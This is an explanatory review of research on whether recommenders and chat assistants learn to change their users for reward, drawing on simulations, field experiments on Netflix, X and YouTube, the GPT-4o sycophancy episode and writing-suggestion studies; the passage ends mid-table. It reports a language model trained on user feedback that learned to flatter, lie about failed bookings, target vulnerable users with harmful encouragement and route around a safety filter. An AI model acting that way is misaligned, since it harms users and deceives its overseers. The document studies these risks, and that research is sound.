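The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find a way to change people that serves its objective, if such a way exists. Because the researchers wrote the polarizing response into the rules, the simulation can't show that real people respond that way. They call their model of polarization greatly simplified. Sparr likewise says the thesis doesn't prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods.

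The rule does have some basis in research on people, as it draws on a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on Twitter can increase political polarization. But *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts that finding with a two-month field experiment on Facebook, in which exposure to opposing news outlets reduced affective polarization, or hostility towards political opponents. The effect may therefore depend on the kind of content.

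*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a larger experiment, with 23,377 American users during the 2020 presidential election. The researchers cut these users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third, so they saw more from the other side. Eight measures of the users' attitudes, including affective polarization and ideological extremity, didn't measurably change. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a review of earlier research, concludes that seeing opposing content online doesn't appear to moderate people's views.

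If the null result holds generally, the simulated recommender's second phase would waste a quarter of its recommendations. However, these experiments measured attitudes, while the simulation depends on how much more often people click on their own side's content after seeing the other side's. A person's attitudes can change without her clicks changing, and vice versa. A real user can also close the app during the second phase, whereas a simulated one stays for all 30 items. Audits of real platforms can address some of these questions.

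The political rule is a doubtful means of user tampering, but a recommender could still tamper with users by other means. For example, some people might click more after building a habit or following a story for a week, and the same reasoning about early losses and later clicks would apply.

### When a short-sighted learner starts to invest

Krueger and colleagues showed that rewarding a recommender only for its next click can fail to prevent tampering. An engineer might try this because a one-step learner never accepts a worse result now to get a better one later. The team designed two very simple "unit tests" in which a learner can make that trade, and the learner passes if it ignores the opportunity.

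In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. Raising the second forecast from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error. A learner that looks ahead would still make the worse forecast if the first number normally varied enough, much as the political recommender makes a few unpopular recommendations.

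The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set their learners to count only the current reward, so a properly short-sighted one should defect.

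Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but many failed when the researchers added population-based training, the outer loop from their toy news service. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20%. It also randomly adjusts settings such as how fast they learn. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

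The outer loop compares learners by their reward in the last round of an interval, and that reward depends partly on what they did in the round before. A learner that has been cooperating therefore has an advantage over one that has been defecting, and the loop tends to copy the cooperator, even though each learner's own training counts only the current round's reward.

That explanation requires at least two rounds between copies, yet learners also cooperated when copying happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. A lone defector among cooperators outscores them by half a point for one round, and the loop copies it. After that, it scores half a point less than they do for as long as it keeps defecting, which makes it hard for defection to spread.

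They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, which failed in 10 of 30 runs. These learners mostly repeated their previous move, so they usually cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −½. That made cooperation look about as good as defection.

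The Q-learning failures occurred only when the researchers gave each learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Otherwise, the learners always defected. The results with population-based training didn't depend on a contrived start, and they are more relevant to companies because a team that uses A/B tests to choose between recommenders also runs an outer loop. The team may select a recommender that has made its users easier to please, even if the team trained every version only on the next click.

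### The toy news service again

The same researchers' news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Over a few hundred steps, its audience typically collapsed to a single type of user. The loyalty rule makes this more likely, because more loyal users turn up more often.

Population-based training sped up the changes in users but also made the recommender more accurate, so the extra change might have come from better recommendations. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those with population-based training changed their users more than ordinary ones did when accuracy was above about 60%, but less when it was below that. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive. The pattern appeared only when the audience started out roughly balanced and its makeup changed faster than individual users'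 interests.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although ten learners with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that setting, because the separate copies of the audience diverge and a recommender that has adapted to one may be poorly suited to the next.

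## Evidence from deployed recommenders

When a real recommender's predictions improve, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned, its users' wants have changed, or they have picked up habits that happen to suit it. Suppose the readers of a news app clicked on 40% of its recommendations in January and 50% in December. Its engineers could make three comparisons. They could bring back the January system, including what it then knew about each reader, for a random group of readers. They could show the same random articles to regular readers and to a holdout group, whose members they had picked at random in January to get no personalized recommendations. They could also compare what the two groups read outside the app. In the simplest cases, they would find:

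| Cause of the improvement | Click rate with the January system | Regular readers and holdout group, same articles | Reading outside the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned | 40% | Click alike | Alike |
| Readers' wants changed | 50% | Click differently | Different |
| Readers learned a habit | 50% | Click differently | Alike |

The habit might be opening whatever is at the top because that is quicker than scrolling. The holdout group accounts for other reasons that people's wants change, such as an election.

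Real results would be harder to interpret, since all three things can happen at once and a new taste might not show up outside the app. Asking people what they want would help, but Ashton and Franklin point out that people may misreport their preferences and that a question's wording can influence the answer.

Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people gaming them. Twitter published some of its code but not its models' weights, the learned numbers that an auditor would most need. A company also has little reason to help researchers show something that would damage its reputation.

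A recommender's influence is easy to overestimate. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon shopper who looks at winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count of clicks would include that visit in the recommender's influence, though she might have searched for a hat anyway. Netflix attributes about 80% of viewing hours to recommendations, but *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by only 16%.

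### Netflix's frozen recommender

Netflix ran an experiment much like the January comparison, with 8,559,252 subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, it kept one group on a frozen version of its recommender while another group got every update. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report that the updates increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%. Viewing also shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

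The study measured satisfaction in a limited way, through thumbs-up ratings and how long people kept watching. The updates led to 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings per person. But among the titles people watched long enough to be asked for a rating, a slightly smaller share got a thumbs-up, and the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings didn't measurably change. The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, suggest that people were playing some extra titles they cared less about.

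The metric closest to predictability was based on which homepage row users played a title from. Each title scored the reciprocal of its row number, so one from the first row scored 1 and one from the fourth scored ¼. The average score rose by 0.1%. That could mean the recommender was better at guessing what users wanted, or that users were slightly more inclined to play whatever was near the top.

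Aridor and colleagues attribute the gains to better inference from the same data. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the updates also changed people's tastes. The gains were stable or grew over the 60 days, which fits either explanation. Most subscribers had presumably used Netflix's recommender before the experiment. Any changes it had made to their tastes in earlier years would be present in both groups, so the comparison wouldn't reveal them.

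The shift away from hits doesn't show that individuals became less predictable either. Suppose 100 listeners each play jazz half the time and rock half the time. A year later, 50 of them play only jazz and 50 play only rock. The service still plays equal amounts of both, but the entropy of each listener's next choice of genre has fallen from 1 bit to zero.

This may explain some of the conflicting findings about music. Aridor and colleagues cite a field experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues as evidence that personalization can increase engagement while spreading consumption across more products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites Anderson and colleagues for a decline in the diversity of listening over time. Both could be right if each person's listening narrows towards different music. But narrower listening wouldn't prove that anyone's tastes had changed, because a recommender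 could also cause it by identifying someone's favourite genre and offering the others less often.

Researchers such as Chaney and colleagues (2018) have used simulations to study such feedback loops. A simulation can compare the same users with and without a recommender, which a field study can't. But *The Diversity Paradox revisited* cautions that simulation results depend on assumptions that may not hold for real people, while field studies face short observation periods and platform restrictions.

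### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recruited 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, it raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, stopping for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

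The reminders increased use instead of reducing it. During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, night-time use was still 3.6% higher. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, and so couldn't have received the boost, the groups did not differ.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it seldom showed them any and never collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. The reminders supplied that data. Over the next eight weeks, the treatment group's feeds contained relatively more games, anime and sport, and less about books and cars. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had already appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds. On this account, the feeds changed because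 the recommender had better data about its users, whose tastes stayed the same.

Some of the results fit less well. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment's own share of the feed rose by only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for games. In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch what the app recommended. A better-matched feed could have this effect, but so could a change in the users. The data would look much the same if people had got into the habit of watching videos at 3 a.m.

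The experiment measured how much people watched, but not how they felt about being awake. It also could not detect a strategy that the recommender had learned, because the platform's staff chose the boost and intended the opposite result. But if one extra clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day can lead to weeks of additional use, then there are delayed rewards that a long-horizon learner could exploit.

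### Political opinions on X and Facebook

Most field experiments on social media measure political opinions instead. In summer 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that contained only accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

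Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made their opinions more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't measurably change.

Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following such accounts after they left the algorithmic feed, which likely explains the difference. The researchers acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways they couldn't measure.

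This asymmetry matters for interpreting the experiments that Meta and academic researchers ran during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of one experiment, replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Another experiment, which cut exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook, also found no change in attitudes. These results are good evidence that altering a feed for a few months doesn't undo any effects it has already had on users, but much weaker evidence that it never had any.

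Even a lasting change in opinion counts as user tampering only if the recommender caused the change because doing so raised later engagement. X's algorithm could raise engagement more simply, by showing popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one, so people may have used X more because the posts were more entertaining. In that case, the change in their politics was a by-product. The experiment didn't measure whether people's new opinions made them use X more or made them easier to predict.

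*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing that link, because the experiment changed people's feelings and also measured their engagement. The researchers had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

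Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. The researchers equate each effect with about three years of change in American society. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on time spent on X, number of visits, reposts or likes. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If these findings are right, making people hostile would do little to increase engagement, either straight away or later.

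However, the engagement results are too imprecise to settle the matter. Participants who saw more hostile posts liked 5.46% of posts, against 4.48% in the control group, but this 22% relative difference wasn't statistically significant. Netflix cares about effects a hundred times smaller, such as a 0.21% increase in the number of days on which people watch something. Measuring an effect a hundred times smaller with the same relative precision generally takes ten thousand times as many people. The hostile-post experiment had 529 participants, so it would have needed over 5 million, which is feasible for Netflix but not for independent academics.

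### Bots that imitate YouTube viewers

Experiments on people show how they respond to a feed. Audits with bots can show what the recommender does, which outsiders otherwise struggle to see.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right videos. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched 60 videos the person had watched. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

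The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the real person had. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage for at least 90 videos.

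This is strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's recommender pulls people towards extremes, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about whether YouTube changes its users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between a person's viewing and the bots' viewing as the person's own preference. If YouTube's earlier recommendations had helped form that person's tastes, the method would count their effect as preference too. The bots could not show such an effect, because they have no tastes to change. The study measured the partisanship of videos, not anyone's opinions, satisfaction or predictability.

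In a short audit, tampering could even look like moderation. The simulated Q-learning recommender showed left-wing users mostly right-wing items for a quarter of each session, to get more clicks on left-wing items afterwards. An auditor who watched only that quarter would have concluded that it was exposing them to opposing views. The YouTube bots also did several months of viewing in two or three days, and the researchers can't rule out that YouTube would have responded differently at normal speed.

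### How far ahead the platforms look

In 2023, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reported that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering more powerful reinforcement learning to optimize long-term metrics. One original motive was to reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks but may put people off coming back. But optimizing over a longer horizon also increases the incentive for user tampering.

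The platforms in the two recent experiments have disclosed little about this. Aridor and colleagues say that Netflix's recommender optimizes for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which the company uses as proxies for whether people will stay subscribed. According to Luo and colleagues, the Chinese platform scores each video by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted to reflect its business goals. Neither description shows whether any part of the system plans over a long series of recommendations.

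None of these studies shows a deployed recommender deliberately shifting people's preferences to raise its later reward. Doubters can point to the moderating effect of YouTube's recommendations, the wider range of titles watched on Netflix and the lack of any clear engagement benefit from hostility on X. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call popular accounts of widespread algorithmic manipulation overstated.

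But none of the studies was designed to find such a strategy. The experiments on X varied the feed without varying how far ahead its algorithm optimized, and the YouTube audit involved no human users. The Netflix study was large enough to detect small effects, but it tested several updates together and didn't separate changes in users' tastes from better recommendations. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* concludes that researchers can't rule out learned manipulation, and warns that subtle, long-term forms might go unnoticed without specific monitoring.

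A platform could test fairly directly whether a recommender shifts its users' tastes towards ones that earn more clicks. It would train one recommender to maximize clicks in the current session and another to maximize clicks over several months, assign users to them at random, and later show everyone the same unpersonalized items. If the users of the long-horizon recommender had shifted further, its longer horizon would be the likely cause. Companies that run holdback experiments already have nearly everything they need for this test, but they have no reason to publish the result.

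## Chat assistants trained on their users' approval

Chat assistants are built on large language models, programs trained on an enormous number of examples to continue text. Companies then train the models further with reinforcement learning, using scores for their answers as the reward. The scores have traditionally come from paid annotators or from a preference model that predicts which answers people would favour. A company can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its app, which provide free data about what its customers like.

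Suppose an assistant comments on business plans, and the share of its answers that get a thumbs-up rises from 60% in spring to 75% in autumn. The assistant may have got better at finding mistakes, or it may have started praising plans that it used to criticize. Its users may also have become quicker to approve, perhaps because they no longer check its figures. An accountant who graded both sets of answers could tell better advice from flattery. To check whether the users had changed, the company could bring back the spring version for some of them, as in the news app's January comparison. Flattery can raise approval without changing users, because people already like praise.

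Users also tell an assistant a great deal about themselves, so a model trained on their approval can learn which tricks work on which people. A model trained on annotators' scores usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, and can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to thousands of simulated users, played by a second language model that also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the assistant on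 these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and used the updated model in the next round.

They built four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn approval:

| Setting | What the trained assistant did | Why the simulated user approved |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouraged drinking, theft or violence | The user already wanted to do it |
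| Booking | Claimed that a failed booking had succeeded | The user couldn't see the error |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks | The user tried it and enjoyed it |
| Politics | Agreed with extreme opinions | The user already held them |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, asked for permission to sell medication from her workplace and replace it after she won. The trained assistant called her plan clever. Three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

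Most people who talk to a therapist presumably wouldn't approve of being encouraged to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

For example, suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 2, while gameable users rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone honest advice earns an average rating of 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest honest advice earns 8.02. This is only 0.10 more than honest advice for everyone, but the score includes no penalty to offset the gain. An assistant that couldn't tell the two groups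 apart would score higher by encouraging everyone only if more than about 55% of users were gameable.

In the main experiment, users' profiles suggested whether they were gullible, which made the groups easy to tell apart. But the assistant also learned to target people when the only clue was their favourite colour. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. Half the users in these two tests were gameable, so the tests don't show that the assistant could find a rare group from such weak clues.

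### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the model's scores did not differ from the original model's, even without the safety examples.

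A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the conversations to filter out harmful ones before training. None of the four versions of this filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

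That result is close to Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would steer its user away from requests it expected to fail. The lie exploited what the user couldn't see but didn't try to change her wish to travel. With the filter, the assistant instead tried to change that wish by asking about the weather. However, the researchers counted the assistant's attempts to dissuade people, not the trips people gave up.

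Otherwise, in most of these results the assistant exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in preferences or values. The advice setting comes closest to user tampering. Its users were undecided, the assistant made them much more likely to take the risky step, and taking it raised their later ratings. But the researchers had specified that the step led to a good experience, which they acknowledge was unrealistic.

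The experiment had no real users, partly because exposing people to such a model would have been unethical. Williams and colleagues point to a study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were correct. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon would make manipulation worse.

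### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that each looked beneficial but may together have caused sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

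An extra signal can have this effect without being large. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings count for 10% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

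OpenAI's checks before release included an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the model because of the users' response. An A/B test that measures approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning approval. Instead, it selects for the same trait again, like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added to their learners.

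OpenAI's account is credible because the company was admitting a mistake, but it is the company's own early assessment. It doesn't compare the model with one trained without the thumbs data, which would show how much that signal contributed. The episode also gives little reason to think that users changed. People in the test liked the new model after a short trial, and the full release lasted only a few days, so the model was probably satisfying a taste users already had.

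In a first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help if people tire of flattery or come to regret the advice. But, as with recommenders, a longer horizon also increases the reward the system can get from changing its users.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Thumbs data can also show what kinds of conversation people approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The first two authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

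They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This has little to do with how many options she has, and even a prisoner could be empowered in this sense. A single transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the study mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes:

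- **Reality distortion:** in a severe case, the assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over many personal decisions, for instance by sending messages to a partner exactly as the assistant wrote them.

One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Anthropic puts the severe rates at roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

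Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Even a low error rate can also distort estimates of rare events. If the model wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the reported rate for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their figures aren't precise estimates. On the other hand, the study could miss harm that people never mentioned or that built up over several conversations.

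The analysis of approval used a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three scales. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, often because they had expressed regret. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average; people who don't know that an answer misled them have no reason to mark it down.

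This correlation doesn't show that training on approval caused the behaviour. Users usually asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and people who get what they ask for tend to be pleased. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether training with a preference model could make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to pick the best answer from samples of different sizes. Picking from a larger sample imitates stronger training, so if the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, they would have become more common as the sample grew. Their share barely changed in either direction. On these prompts, then,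 this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would have neither caused the problem nor corrected it. We can't infer from this what would happen if a company used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly as the reward.

Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters, different people may have been leaving ratings, or better models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they didn't follow individual users.

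### The same users over time

Several experiments in 2026 followed individuals over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a survey for another, and no personal information for a third.

Memory made little difference. It didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of the impossible suggestions in a final task. They did accept slightly more of the plausible ones, and the number of personal details they shared rose faster. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the many comparisons, so they may be due to chance.

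The group without personalization is more informative because its chatbot started afresh every day, much like a frozen recommender, and so can't have learned anything about its users between sessions. Yet people rated it 0.14 points more useful with each session and also felt closer to it. They may have become easier to please, but they may also have learned to ask better questions or found the later topics more suitable.

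A 14-day trial of a companion chatbot called PAIR found a similar rise. According to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), average helpfulness ratings rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while people's opening messages became 3.37% shorter each day, which compounds to about 36% over 13 days. PAIR remembered earlier conversations, so people may have had less to explain.

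The best evidence that flattery changes people comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one from the start. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood but didn't rate it as any more helpful.

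Their attitudes to other people changed too. The gap between their willingness to seek advice from friends and family and their willingness to seek it from the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. The first result is a preference shift, and a company that earns money from use could profit from it. But the researchers produced the flattery with written instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training on approval would lead a chatbot to this strategy.

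How much people choose to use a chatbot is harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a four-week randomized study by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot people received had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but their loneliness may have led them to use it more.

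After its rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose between several personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 other people try all three of their chatbots, unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the rest to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

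## Writing with suggestions from a language model

Phone keyboards suggest words above the keys, and Gmail's Smart Compose suggests ways to finish a sentence. These programs can make a person's writing more predictable without being rewarded for it or learning anything from her.

It happens in four steps:

1. A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and the program displays the likeliest ones.
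2. The writer decides whether to accept. Reading a word and tapping it usually takes less effort than thinking of one and typing it, so she may settle for a word that is only close to what she had in mind.
3. The accepted word becomes part of the text from which the model works out its next suggestion.
4. After many such choices, the finished text has a higher probability under the model than the one she would have written alone.

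Suppose a writer captioning a photo of a baseball game is about to type "hitter", to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 64. The keyboard suggests "man", with a probability of 1 in 4. A word's surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability, so accepting the suggestion reduces the surprise from 6 bits to 2. If she makes a swap like this at one word in ten, her text loses an average of 0.4 bits per word.

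The model learned only to predict existing text. Its training did not depend on whether writers would later accept its suggestions, so training did not reward it for changing anyone.

Suggestions may also make different writers' texts more alike, which researchers call homogenization, and a writer may keep her new words or opinions after she switches the assistant off. Evidence for one of these effects isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

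### Captions with fewer surprises

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to caption 12 photos each on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the photos, showed them only when the model was confident for another four, and showed none for the rest. They called a word predictable if it was among the model's top three guesses before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard showed those guesses.

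| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 7.93 | 6.69 | 55% |
| Shown when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 57% |
| Always shown | 8.31 | 5.55 | 61% |

With suggestions always on, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption, even though the instructions asked for specific captions and promised a bonus for the most specific and accurate ones. The model had no access to the photos, so its suggestions changed how people described them without adding any information about what they showed.

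Arnold and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that people substitute one word for another, as with "man" for "hitter". The other is that they skip words. Someone typing "a green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested just as she is about to type "green", tap it, and leave the colour out. In 69% of the captions people wrote without suggestions, there was at least one place where a suggestion could have prompted a skip like this. Skipping would also explain why captions were shorter with suggestions. If people simply wanted to save effort, they would have the most reason to be brief when typing every letter by hand.

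The writers liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard was most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave 206 votes to the one that always showed suggestions and 20 to the one without them. Captions written with suggestions also had fewer typing errors. A company that relied on its users' opinions would not have noticed the missing words.

The experiment compares the same people with and without suggestions, so it is good evidence that suggestions can make text more probable under the model that offers them. The size of the effect in other settings is less certain. The captions were one sentence long, the model was small and had been trained on captions, and Arnold and colleagues decline to claim that commercial keyboards have effects of the same kind and size. Longer suggestions probably have a larger effect. Arnold's dissertation (2020), which includes this line of work,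 reports that suggesting phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did.

### When writers become more alike

Text can become more probable under a language model without becoming much more uniform. Suppose 100 people write about what schools should teach, and each has a main argument that nobody else would use. If an assistant suggests an argument to each writer at random from 50 common ones, and everyone accepts, every essay becomes more probable under the model, but any two writers have only a 2% chance of using the same argument. If the assistant instead always suggests the argument the model rates most probable, and everyone accepts, all 100 writers use the same one.

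For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model trained only to continue text, while InstructGPT had been trained further on human feedback. Writers using either model could press a key to see five possible continuations. The researchers then had another model reduce each essay to its key points and measured how much the key points overlapped between essays.

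| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
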